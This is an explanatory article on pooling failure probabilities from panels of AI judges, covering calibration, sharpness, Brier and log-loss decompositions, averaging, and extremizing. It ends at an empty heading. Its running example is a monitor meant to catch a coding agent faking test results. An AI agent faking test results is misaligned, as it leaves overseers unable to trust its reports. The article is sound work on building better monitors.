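# Averaging AI judges: calibration, sharpness and the detection of rare failures

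## What do calibration and sharpness mean for a panel of AI judges?

An AI judge is an AI system that scores the output or conduct of another AI system. Developers use judges to grade answers, monitor agents and supply the reward signal in training. Single judges make mistakes, so developers often have a panel of several judges score the same item. They usually have to combine the panel's scores into one number before acting on them.

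Suppose a company runs a coding agent and wants to catch the agent faking test results. Let Y = 1 if an output is faked in this way, which we call a failure, and Y = 0 if it is sound. Five judges read one transcript and give failure probabilities of 2%, 3%, 1%, 5% and 60%. The average is 14.2%, the median is 3% and the maximum is 60%. Which of these should the company use?

This case uses two ordinary practices, asking AI judges for probabilities and combining a panel's judgments into one probability. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a large language model (LLM) for a single number between 0 and 1, the probability that one response is better than another. *Who can we trust?* (2026) examines a "jury" of LLMs whose probabilities are averaged. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, turned the votes of panels of 38 to 174 judges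 into one probability per item, on the grounds that evaluators increasingly need to know how confident to be as well as which response won.

The right number depends on what the company does with it. The company may add up the probabilities over a month of transcripts to estimate how many failures occurred, in which case the probabilities have to be right on average. It may sort the transcripts and send the top few hundred to human reviewers, in which case only the order matters. Or it may use the number to trigger an alarm that halts the agent above some threshold. If the company chose that threshold by weighing false alarms against misses, the probabilities have to be right near it. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) gives the rule that a threshold θ suits a user who considers a false alarm θ/(1 − θ) times as bad as a miss. An engineer who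 thinks a missed failure is nine times as bad as a false alarm should set the alarm at 10%, but this works only if about 10% of the transcripts given a probability near 10% are failures.

### Three properties of a probability

A judge is calibrated if the failure probabilities it gives match how often the items are failures. For example, one in five of the transcripts it marks 20% should be failures. In symbols, p = E[Y|p], where E[Y|p] is the observed failure rate among items given probability p. A judge is overconfident if its probabilities are too extreme for its evidence and underconfident if they are not extreme enough. The same definitions apply to a panel once it has a single output.

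Sharpness is how widely the stated probabilities spread around the base rate, the share of all items that are failures. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007), which covers forecasts of quantities such as wind speed, defines it as the concentration of each forecast distribution. The two definitions agree for a yes-or-no event. A forecast of p has variance p(1 − p), and the average of that variance over all items is m(1 − m) − Var(p), where m is the mean stated probability. With m fixed, a wider spread of p lowers the average variance, which means forecasts are closer to 0 or 1.

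Gneiting and colleagues stress that sharpness is a property of the forecasts alone, while calibration is a joint property of the forecasts and the events. A developer can therefore measure a panel's sharpness without labelled items, but needs labels to measure its calibration, and the result holds only for the population the labels came from. If failures become three times as common next month, a panel that was calibrated this month may no longer be.

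Resolution is how widely the true failure rates differ between items that received different probabilities, or Var(E[Y|p]). It measures how informative a judge's probability is about the outcome. Some papers, including *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (Sun, Song and Hero, 2023), use "sharpness" for this quantity. For a calibrated judge, p equals E[Y|p], so resolution equals sharpness in the sense used here, the spread of p. The two can differ greatly if the judge is miscalibrated. For example, a judge that assigns 0% or 100% by coin toss has maximal sharpness but no resolution.

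### Scoring rules

Comparing judges requires a penalty that depends on the stated probability and the outcome. The Brier score is the squared error, (p − Y)². Log loss is −log p when the item is a failure and −log(1 − p) when it is sound. Lower is better for both.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it really assigns. For the Brier score the check takes one line. If the true probability of failure is q and the report is p, the expected penalty is

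q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest at p = q and nowhere else. The plain absolute error |p − Y| looks just as natural and fails the test. Its expected value is q + p(1 − 2q), so whenever q is below one half the best report is zero. A developer who trained a judge on absolute error would teach it to output 0% for a transcript with a 40% chance of being a failure.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace proper scoring rules to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. They also note that two proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Log loss differs from the Brier score mainly at extreme probabilities, because it has no upper limit. A single failure that was given a probability of zero makes the mean log loss infinite.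 Dimitriadis and colleagues found that, for solar flare forecasts, the Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193) but an infinite log loss, compared with Dublin's 0.587. Li avoids infinite losses by clipping every probability to the range from 0.001 to 0.999.

### What the Brier score is made of

The mean Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

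E(p − Y)² = Var(Y) − Var(E[Y|p]) + E(p − E[Y|p])².

Var(Y) is the uncertainty in the outcome itself. It equals π(1 − π), where π is the base rate, and no judge can change it. The second term, resolution, is subtracted because a judge that sorts items into groups with different failure rates removes some of that uncertainty. The last term, miscalibration, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the failure rate among items given that probability.

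Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, credits this form to 1973 work by the meteorologist Allan Murphy and illustrates it with stylized forecasters. They predict the sum of two independent random parts, each with variance 1, and only the first part is knowable in advance. A forecaster who knows nothing and always predicts the mean has a squared error of 2, with no miscalibration and no resolution. A second, who knows the first part and reports it, has an error of 1. A third knows the first part but reports it with the sign reversed. This report contains the same information as the second forecaster's, so it has the same resolution, but its miscalibration is 4 and its total error is 5, much worse than always predicting the mean.

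Judges can be like the third forecaster. Li shows that, if judges err independently given the truth, a judge that is right 30% of the time is exactly as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, provided someone has labels that reveal that the first judge's votes need flipping.

Pohle's more realistic forecaster gets a noisy reading of the knowable part and takes that reading at face value, which is a simple case of overconfidence. With a noise variance of one half, the error is 1.5. Shrinking every reading to two thirds of its size removes the miscalibration and lowers the error to 1.33. No adjustment of the reading can remove the rest of the error that the noise adds.

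### A thousand outputs with ten failures

If 10 of 1,000 outputs are failures, the base rate is 1%. A judge that gives every output a 1% probability of failure is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 1% of those outputs are failures, but it doesn't identify any of the failures.

The second judge picks out 20 suspicious outputs, 8 of which are failures, and gives each a 40% probability of failure. It gives each of the other 980 outputs, 2 of which are failures, a probability of about 0.2%. This judge is calibrated too. The third judge separates the outputs in the same way but doubles every probability, to 80% and about 0.4%.

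| | Always 1% | Separates, calibrated | Separates, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, Var(p) | 0 | 0.0031 | 0.0124 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0031 | 0.0031 |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0 | 0.0032 |
| Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.0068 | 0.0100 |
| Log loss | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.036 |
| Estimated number of failures | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Failures among the 20 highest scores | 0.2 (by chance) | 8 | 8 |

The constant judge estimates the failure rate perfectly, while the doubling judge is off by a factor of two. But the constant judge can't help choose which outputs a person should read, and the doubling judge ranks them as well as the calibrated judge. If the scores are used to trigger an alarm, the effect of doubling depends on the threshold. At 10%, the calibrated and doubled versions raise the same 20 alarms. At 50%, which suits a user who minds a false alarm as much as a miss, the calibrated judge raises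 no alarms and misses all 10 failures. The doubled judge raises 20 alarms, 12 of them false, and misses 2 failures, for a total of 14 errors.

The doubled judge has a slightly worse Brier score than the constant judge that finds nothing. Doubling the output of any calibrated judge (so long as nothing passes 100%) adds miscalibration equal to the resolution plus the square of the base rate. The doubled judge's Brier score therefore always equals the base rate, here 0.0100, however well the judge separates the items. By log loss, the doubled judge is much better than the constant one. Both scores are proper, but they disagree about which of these two flawed judges is better. With failures this rare, the gaps between Brier scores are also small in absolute terms.

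### Ranking is a separate matter

The doubled judge can be repaired by halving its scores. Recalibration generalizes this by fitting a map from raw scores to observed failure rates on labelled items. A strictly increasing map can change calibration completely without changing the order of the items.

The usual measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of failures flagged against the share of sound items flagged as the threshold moves, and the area equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen sound item. *proxymate* (2026) proves that recalibrating with a strictly increasing map doesn't change AUC, because the map preserves the order of every pair of scores. It concludes that fixing a bad ranking requires a better score. Because of this invariance, *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal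 ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) describes AUC as a measure of a classifier's potential predictive ability rather than its actual value in use.

Such a map also preserves resolution, as does any one-to-one map, even one that reverses the order of the scores, but a map that merges different scores does not. Sun and colleagues quantify the loss for the common method of sorting scores into bins and replacing each score with its bin's failure rate. Using fewer bins makes the estimated rates more reliable but hides more of the real differences between items. Under their assumptions, the best number of bins grows only with the cube root of the number of labelled items.

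Experiments also show that probabilities can improve without rankings improving. Song, Li and Liu (2026), in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, estimated the chance that a model's final answer would be correct, using only the reasoning it had produced so far. On problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics contest, tracking a simple confidence score improved the Brier score by 0.182 over a calibrated baseline, but its AUC was 0.107 below that of the best standard baseline. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* reports that monotone calibration brought judges' scores closer to the right overall level but did not improve the choices based on them.

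Recalibrating a panel's average doesn't change the panel's ranking, but recalibrating each judge before averaging can, a complication that doesn't arise with a single judge. Suppose two judges give output A probabilities of 50% and 6%, and both give output B 30%. A averages 28% and B averages 30%, so B ranks first. Now suppose labelled data show that both judges overstate, and that squaring their probabilities corrects them. A's probabilities become 25% and 0.36%, which average about 12.7%, while both of B's become 9%. A now ranks first, although neither judge's own ordering has changed. The proof in *proxymate* therefore covers recalibration after averaging, but not before it.

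### The goal, and the question about averaging

The standard aim of forecasting, as Gneiting and colleagues put it, is to maximize sharpness subject to calibration. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the decomposition shows why. When miscalibration is zero, the score is Var(Y) − Var(p), so the sharpest calibrated judge is the best one. In the general setting, the principle began as a conjecture. Pal (2009), in *On a Conjectured Sharpness Principle for Probabilistic Forecasting with Calibration*, proved a weak form of it, which says that a calibrated forecaster is never sharper, as measured by average variance, than one who knows the true distribution.

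Pohle objects that real forecasters are rarely perfectly calibrated, so a rule that assumes perfect calibration has limited use. Pohle proposes reducing miscalibration and increasing resolution together, while accepting that improving one may worsen the other. This approach suits a panel of AI judges better, because we shouldn't expect their raw output to be calibrated.

Averaging the judges reduces the miscalibration term only under some conditions. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) shows that averaging can make calibrated forecasts miscalibrated. A common claim is that averaging improves calibration but harms the detection of rare failures, so developers must trade one for the other. The part about calibration needs those conditions.

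The second half of the claim concerns resolution and ranking. A result that Pohle proves for forecasts in general implies that a panel's full list of probabilities always has at least as much resolution as any single number computed from it. Averaging may lose some of that resolution. The transcript with scores of 2%, 3%, 1%, 5% and 60% averages 14.2%, and so does one with scores of 14%, 15%, 13%, 14% and 15%. If both kinds of transcript fail equally often, averaging loses nothing here. But if the 60% tends to come from a judge that noticed something the others missed, averaging merges two groups that a reviewer would want to keep apart. Is either half of the claim true, and for which panels?

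## Does averaging judges improve calibration?

Whether averaging improves calibration depends on how the judges err. If every judge is calibrated but they sometimes give different probabilities, their average is miscalibrated and errs towards underconfidence. If the judges are overconfident, averaging can correct this, but only to the extent that they disagree. Researchers have mostly found AI judges to be overconfident, so averaging them often appears to improve calibration. It stops helping if the judges make the same mistakes, and it can make calibration worse if they have already been calibrated.

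### Averaging calibrated judges

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any non-trivial weighted average of distinct, calibrated probabilities is uncalibrated and lacks sharpness. They concluded that an average needs recalibration even when every forecast in it is calibrated.

Gneiting and Ranjan credit two earlier results. In 1995 Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera showed that averaging probabilities of a yes-or-no event is not "coherent". This means that if forecasters disagree, but each correctly reports the probability its own evidence implies, the average can't always be the probability that all the reports together imply. In 2004 Hora proved that the average of two different calibrated forecasts of a continuous quantity, such as a temperature, is never calibrated.

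The proof for two judges is short. Let p₁ and p₂ be their failure probabilities and let the panel's output be q = wp₁ + (1 − w)p₂, with w strictly between 0 and 1. Calibration of the first judge means that E[Y|p₁] = p₁, so E[Yp₁] = E[p₁²], and the same holds for the second judge. Therefore

E[Yq] = wE[p₁²] + (1 − w)E[p₂²].

Squaring q and taking the expectation gives

E[q²] = w²E[p₁²] + (1 − w)²E[p₂²] + 2w(1 − w)E[p₁p₂].

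Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

E[Yq] − E[q²] = w(1 − w)E[(p₁ − p₂)²].

If q were calibrated, the left side would be zero. The right side is zero only if the two judges always give the same probability.

The equation also shows the direction of the error. Each judge's mean probability equals the base rate, so q's mean does too, and the slope of a regression of Y on q is

1 + w(1 − w)E[(p₁ − p₂)²] / Var(q).

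A calibrated output has a slope of 1. A slope above 1 means that the failure rate rises faster than q, so items with a high q tend to fail more often than q implies, and items with a low q less often.

Suppose half of all items are failures and two judges are each right 80% of the time, with errors that are independent given the truth. Each judge gives an 80% probability of failure when it classifies an item as a failure and 20% otherwise, so each is calibrated. When both give 80%, the average is also 80%, but two independent judgments that agree are stronger evidence than one. Both judges give 80% on 64% of the failures and on only 4% of the sound items, so the true failure rate is 0.64/0.68, or 94%. When both give 20%, the true rate is 6%. When they disagree, the average and the true rate are both 50%, so the slope of the true failure rate against the average is 1.47.

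The average is still more useful than either judge. Its Brier score is 0.131, compared with 0.160 for a single judge, and it separates the items better, with a resolution of 0.132 compared with 0.090. It "lacks sharpness" in the sense that its probabilities spread less widely, with a sharpness of 0.061 compared with 0.090 for a single judge. Recalibrating the average would lower its Brier score further, to 0.118.

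With rare failures the gap can be larger. The calibrated judge in the earlier example gives 40% to 20 of 1,000 outputs, including 8 of the 10 failures. If a second judge is equally good and errs independently, we should expect both to give 40% to about 6.5 outputs. Roughly 98% of these are failures, but their average score is still 40%, so an alarm set at 50% would miss them.

About 27 other outputs get 40% from only one of the two judges. The judges' average for these outputs is 20%, but only 12% of them are failures. The average is too high for this group and too low for the group that both judges picked out. The regression slope is 1.52, so the average is underconfident over the whole set of outputs, but it doesn't necessarily understate the chance of failure for each suspicious one.

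Averaging does preserve one weak form of calibration. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, proved that if each member's mean probability for a class matches how often the class occurs, the average has the same property. A company that adds up the panel's probabilities to estimate the month's failures can therefore safely average calibrated judges. The loss of stronger forms of calibration harms users who act on individual probabilities, for instance by setting an alarm threshold.

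Averaging removes a bias in the mean only when some judges overstate the failure rate and others understate it. If every judge's estimate is twice the true rate, the average will be too.

### Disagreement lowers the loss and the confidence

The quantity E[(p₁ − p₂)²] in the proof measures how much the judges disagree. For a panel of any size, let D be the sum of wᵢwⱼ(pᵢ − pⱼ)² over all pairs of judges, where wᵢ is judge i's weight. With equal weights, D is the variance of the judges' probabilities on one item.

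*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026) studies kernel scores, a family of proper scoring rules that includes the Brier score. For any kernel score, the average's loss on an item equals the judges' mean loss minus D, whether or not the item turns out to be a failure and whether or not the judges are calibrated.

The transcript with scores of 2%, 3%, 1%, 5% and 60% has a D of 0.053. If it is a failure, the judges' mean Brier score is 0.789 and the average's is 0.736. If it is sound, the two scores are 0.073 and 0.020. In both cases, the average's Brier score is 0.053 lower than the judges' mean. A single judge can still do better than the average. If the transcript is a failure, the judge that gave 60% has a Brier score of 0.16.

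The log loss of the judges' average can't exceed their mean log loss, because −log p is convex. But log loss is not a kernel score, and the size of the gain from averaging depends on the outcome.

Disagreement also makes the average less confident. A calibrated judge that gives p expects a Brier score of p(1 − p), and over many items it gets what it expects. We can therefore measure overconfidence as

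C = E[(p − Y)²] − E[p(1 − p)],

which is the Brier score that the judge gets minus the one that its own probabilities imply. C is positive for an overconfident judge, negative for an underconfident one and zero for a calibrated one. A zero doesn't prove calibration, since errors in opposite directions can cancel.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derived what averaging does to this quantity. In the notation used here,

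C of the average = mean C of the judges − 2E[D].

If each judge has a C of zero, the average is underconfident by exactly 2E[D]. Krüger proved this for all kernel scores. In the example with two 80% judges, the average's probabilities imply an expected Brier score of 0.189, but its actual score is 0.131. The difference of 0.058 is twice the expected disagreement.

Krüger calls this the dual role of disagreement. One D comes from the better performance and the other from the lower confidence. If a developer picks more diverse judges of the same individual quality, their average will have a better Brier score but will also be more underconfident. The better score therefore doesn't show that calibration improved.

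Underconfidence also depends on the size of the panel. If all pairs of judges disagree equally and have equal weights, E[D] is proportional to (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of judges. Going from two judges to five raises the underconfidence by 60%, and adding more judges after that can raise it by at most another 25%.

Gneiting and Ranjan proved a more general version for forecasts of any numerical quantity. They look at the probability that a forecast assigned to values at or below the one that occurred. If the forecasts are calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12. If the forecasts are too narrow, outcomes fall in their tails too often, which usually makes the variance of these probabilities larger. Forecasts that are too wide make it smaller and are called "overdispersed", the counterpart of underconfident.

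For an average of forecasts, this probability is the average of the members' probabilities. The variance of an average can't exceed the largest variance among its parts, so the average is at least as dispersed as its least dispersed member. If all the members differ and each has the correct dispersion, then under a mild regularity condition the average is overdispersed. Changing the weights doesn't always fix this. Gneiting and Ranjan give an example in which all the forecasts are too wide and no positive weights that sum to one bring the dispersion down to the right level.

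### Averaging overconfident judges

In the formula for C, averaging subtracts 2E[D] from the judges' mean overconfidence. If the judges are overconfident, C is closer to zero than their mean overconfidence as long as E[D] is smaller than that mean. If they disagree more than this, their average is more underconfident than they were overconfident.

Two judges might be right 80% of the time, as before, but give 95% or 5% where 80% or 20% would be right. When both think the item is a failure, their average is 95%. If their errors are independent, the true failure rate is 94%, so the average is almost perfectly calibrated even though both judges are badly overconfident. If the second judge is a copy of the first, the true rate is 80% and the average is as overconfident as either judge. The table adds an intermediate case, in which the judges disagree half as often as independent judges would.

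| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items on which the judges disagree | 32% | 16% | 0% |
| True failure rate when both suspect a failure | 94% | 86% | 80% |
| Average of two calibrated judges | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Average of two overconfident judges | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Averaging uses only the two judges' probabilities, but how much a second opinion should count depends on how much the judges' errors overlap, which can't be determined from those probabilities. In the table, averaging is exactly right for calibrated judges that are copies of each other, and close to right for overconfident judges with independent errors.

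Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) reviewed over fifty years of research in *Forecast combinations* and found that simple averages of forecasts are hard to beat. They also note that averaging works best when the errors fall on opposite sides of the truth, which rarely happens because forecasters tend to use overlapping information and similar methods. AI judges often share training data and designs too, so we shouldn't assume that their errors are independent.

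### What neural-network ensembles showed

Machine-learning researchers met the same problem with ensembles of neural networks before panels of AI judges were common. An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same task whose probabilities are averaged. Early studies often found that averaging improved both accuracy and calibration, and many people assumed that ensembles improve calibration in general.

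Rahaman and Thiery argued that averaging had helped only because the individual networks were overconfident. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. They measured calibration by expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions grouped by confidence. To calibrate the networks, they used temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a single constant fitted on labelled data.

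| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, uncorrected | 70.8% | 9.8% | 0.411 |
| Average of these | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.308 |
| Single networks, each calibrated | 70.8% | 2.1% | 0.396 |
| Average of these | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.331 |
| Average first, then calibrate | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.303 |

Averaging the uncalibrated networks reduced the calibration error by about two fifths, but averaging the calibrated ones multiplied it by six. Accuracy and the Brier score improved in both cases, so someone who looked only at the Brier score would have missed the increase in calibration error. Calibrating after averaging kept the gain in accuracy and avoided most of the calibration error.

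They also varied the size of the ensemble, this time training on only 1,000 images from the simpler CIFAR-10 set. They trained with mixup, which blends pairs of images and typically leaves networks underconfident. The ECE rose from 7.3% for one network to 12.4% for four, 13.4% for eight and 13.9% for fifteen, while the Brier score fell from 0.464 to 0.432. The increases in ECE closely follow the (K − 1)/K pattern, even though ECE is a different measure from C. Replacing the mean with the median or a trimmed mean brought no consistent gain.

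Wu and Gales explain why an ensemble of calibrated networks must be underconfident if it is more accurate than its members are on average. The ensemble averages its members' predictions, so its confidence in its top choice can't exceed their mean confidence in their own top choices. Because the members are calibrated, their mean confidence equals their mean accuracy, which is lower than the ensemble's accuracy.

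Suppose three independent judges are each right on 80% of items and always 80% confident. Their average picks the right side on 89.6% of items, but its mean confidence is only 70.4%, so it is underconfident by about 19 percentage points.

The effect was smaller in Wu and Gales's own experiments on CIFAR-100. For LeNet, an old and weak design, the ensemble's ECE was 11.6% without calibration, 3.2% when they scaled each member before averaging and 2.2% when they scaled the average. For DenseNet-121, one of the stronger designs, all three figures were about 1.6%, so the order of the steps made little difference. The theorem guarantees that averaging distinct calibrated members causes an error, but the error can be too small to matter.

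More recent work supports tuning the ensemble as a whole. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) compared calibrating each network separately with fitting one shared temperature to the averaged output, on image, graph, tabular and text classification. Joint tuning generally matched or improved on separate tuning, though the size of the improvement varied a lot between tasks. Fitting a shared temperature before averaging performed about as well as averaging first and calibrating afterwards. The important step seems to be testing the calibration of the final output.

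Most of the networks in these experiments were near-copies with different random starting points. A panel of judges from several companies may disagree more than these networks did, or less if the judges learned the same tendencies from similar data. The formula for C applies in either case, but we can't predict the size of the disagreement from the image classifier results.

### How overconfident are AI judges?

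Most studies of AI judges measure confidence in a verdict rather than a probability of failure. When there are only two verdicts, it is easy to convert one to the other. A judge that is 95% confident an output is sound gives it a 5% probability of failure.

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers, one correct and one subtly wrong. When they asked each model for its verdict and its confidence, the ECE ranged from 11.8% for Qwen3-235B, which was right on 77% of pairs, to 74.2% for Mistral-Nemo, which was right on 20%. Claude Sonnet 4's ECE was 18.0% and GPT-4o's was 39.3%. Most models were overconfident where their confidence was highest.

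GPT-4o was still poorly calibrated when Tian and colleagues measured its confidence in other ways. Asking it each question ten times and using the share of votes as its confidence gave an ECE of 47.1%, and using the probabilities it assigned to the answer tokens gave 45.1%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current judges may have smaller gaps between confidence and accuracy.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* reports a similar comparison on 490 pairs of responses. In the highest band of stated probabilities, the judge gave the first response an average 88% chance of being better, and it was better 76% of the time. In the highest band of token probabilities, the figures were 98% and 61%. A panel that averages token probabilities may therefore start out much more overconfident than one that averages stated probabilities.

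Sampling one judge repeatedly is a simple substitute for a panel, but the resulting confidence can be poorly calibrated. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) drew ten verdicts from the same model and used the share of votes for the winner as its confidence. On JudgeBench, a judge built on Llama 70B had an ECE of 0.145 using its stated confidence and 0.224 using vote share. For a Qwen 32B judge, the figures were 0.107 and 0.198. Vote share left Llama judges overconfident and Qwen judges underconfident. The Llama result is what we would expect from a judge that repeats the same mistakes, since its votes agree even when they are wrong.

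The same judges looked well calibrated on an easier benchmark, RewardBench, where the ECE of their stated confidence ranged from 0.007 to 0.078. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the judges' high accuracy there. A judge that is almost always very confident will appear calibrated on any items it almost always gets right. A developer who tests a panel on easy examples could conclude that it needs no correction, and then use it on transcripts where it needs correction.

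Their own remedy was to train a small linear model, or probe, on the judge's internal activations to predict whether its verdict was right. This cut the Llama 70B judge's ECE from 0.131 to 0.025 on the correctness part of the benchmark that supplied the training data. A panel of judges corrected this way would have little overconfidence left for averaging to remove, so averaging would tend to make it underconfident, as it did with the calibrated image classifiers.

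Overconfidence isn't universal, though. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, ran a preregistered study of commercial models' confidence in their answers. The models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tests, but substantially underconfident on easy ones. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) covers 15 leading models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, and newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones. Both studies tested models on answering questions, so they are only indirect evidence about judges.

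A judge's calibration may also depend on who wrote the output. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's, whether or not it was correct. For one group of wrong answers, their confidence was close to 0 when the answer was attributed to the user and as high as 60% when it was attributed to them. If a panel includes the model that produced the output, that judge may be too confident that the output is sound, and averaging will reduce the effect of its error but not remove it.

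A single panel can therefore be overconfident on some items and underconfident on others. If Moore's pattern holds for judges, averaging would help on hard transcripts where the judges disagree, but worsen the underconfidence on easy ones. An overall ECE or a single value of C could hide both effects.

Calibration can also change from one task to another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, asked small open models (1.1 to 7 billion parameters) to give the probability that an answer was correct in eight areas, including mathematics, coding and summarization. Across 448 combinations of judge, original task and new task, the raw Brier score on the new task ranged from 0.125 to 0.875, with a mean of 0.414. Each test had only 24 items, so the extremes are partly noise, but the mean is much worse than the 0.25 that a judge would score by always answering 50%.

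Afrin and Shihab also prove that labels from an old task and unlabelled items from a new one can't guarantee calibration on the new task without further assumptions. Even a few new labels help, though. In their experiments, fitting a temperature to 16 labelled items from the new task did harm in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for a correction carried over from the old task.

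## Can pushing the average outward restore the lost sharpness?

Extremizing moves a pooled probability away from a chosen centre to make up for underconfidence. It can restore all the sharpness that averaging removes, but only if the developer uses the base rate as the centre and pushes the right distance. That distance depends on how much evidence the judges share and how confident they were to begin with. Many well-known methods push away from 50% instead, which causes large errors when failures are rare.

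In the earlier example with two independent 80% judges, extremizing with the right settings turns each average into the true failure rate. This raises the panel's sharpness from 0.061 to 0.132, the same as its resolution.

### How extremizing works

The odds of a failure are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The logarithm of the odds is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. A log-odds pool averages the judges' log-odds and turns the result back into a probability. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, added one parameter, a factor a that multiplies the average:

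log(q/(1 − q)) = a × (average of the judges' log-odds).

With a = 1, this is the plain log-odds pool. A factor above 1 pushes the result away from 50%, and a factor below 1 pulls it toward 50%. When both 80% judges suspect a failure, a factor of 2 squares the odds from 4 to 16, which is a probability of 94%.

Satopää and colleagues used forecasts from over 1,300 experts. The forum post *Aggregating forecasts* gives a range of 1.161 to 3.921 for the factor that minimized the Brier score in their data. A pooled forecast of 70% becomes 73% with the lowest factor and 97% with the highest.

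The same push works on an ordinary average. If q is the average probability, the formula q^a/(q^a + (1 − q)^a) raises its odds to the power a. Ranjan and Gneiting, who proved that averages of calibrated forecasts are underconfident, proposed another curve, the beta-transformed linear pool. It replaces q with the probability that a beta-distributed random number falls below q. If the beta distribution's two parameters are both 1, q stays the same, and if they are equal and larger than 1, the curve pushes q away from 50%.

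Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, note that the power formula with a = 2.5 and the beta curve with both parameters set to 5 are hard to tell apart on a graph. The power formula turns an average of 70% into 89%, and the beta curve turns it into 90%. But the curves differ greatly near zero, where most scores lie if failures are rare. An average of 1% becomes about 1 in 98,000 under the power formula and about 1 in 82 million under the beta curve. If even one such item turned out to be a failure, log loss would penalize the beta curve noticeably more.

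Platt scaling, a standard recalibration method, fits a straight line to the log-odds. It replaces log-odds L with aL + b and chooses a and b on labelled items. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, showed that extremizing the log-odds pool is Platt scaling with b = 0. The shift b sets the centre. Pushing L away from a centre c by a factor a gives

c + a(L − c) = aL + (1 − a)c,

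so b = (1 − a)c. A developer with enough labelled items can therefore let the data choose both the factor and the centre.

### Noise and missing information

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why averages of human forecasts tend to be too cautious. One reason is noise. If the best available probability is 99%, a forecaster can err upward by at most one percentage point but downward by almost 99. Errors that are equally common in both directions therefore pull the average towards 50%. They don't bias the median or, arguably, the average of the log-odds.

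This explanation was incomplete, because extremizing also improved the median forecast. Baron and colleagues proposed that forecasters stay closer to 50% because they know they are missing information. Someone who has seen one strong piece of evidence might reasonably say 60% rather than 90%, in case the rest of the evidence points the other way. This caution makes the individual forecaster better calibrated. But if many forecasters say 60% for different reasons, anyone who knew all the reasons could be much more confident.

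In their model, missing information multiplies each forecaster's log-odds by some c below 1, and multiplying by 1/c reverses this. A best factor of 2.5 for the median would suggest that forecasters reported log-odds 40% as large as they would have with full information. If the mean needs a larger factor than the median, the difference is due to noise.

Baron and colleagues found that extremizing each forecast before averaging worked worse than extremizing the average. They suggest this is because extremizing each forecast also exaggerates those on the wrong side of 50%.

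Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, developed the missing-information account into a general framework. They assume that every forecaster is calibrated and that forecasts differ only because forecasters use different parts of the available information. In their simplest example, a coin is drawn at random from a basket containing a fair coin and a two-headed coin, and two forecasters estimate the probability that it has two heads. A forecaster who sees one flip land heads should answer 2/3. If both forecasters saw the same flip, the pooled answer should still be 2/3, but if they saw separate flips that both landed heads, it should be 4/5.

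The forecasters report 2/3 in both cases, so no formula that uses only their reports can be right both times. With separate flips, the answer lies outside the range of the reports, so no average can reach it. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, turned this into a test. If the forecasters are calibrated, the best possible pooled forecast varies at least as much as the most variable forecaster's reports, because it uses at least as much information. A weighted average never varies more than those reports.

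Even when judges have separate evidence, the right factor isn't always the number of judges. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. Two forecasters each see a different flip land heads, and each gives a 2/3 chance that the next flip will too. The right pooled answer is 3/4, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.6. A factor of 2 would give 4/5, as in the basket example, which is too high here because the flips are independent given the coin's bias but not given the result of the next flip. For a panel of judges, a factor equal to the number of judges is right only if their errors are independent among failures and independent among sound items.

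### Does the scoring rule decide which pool to use?

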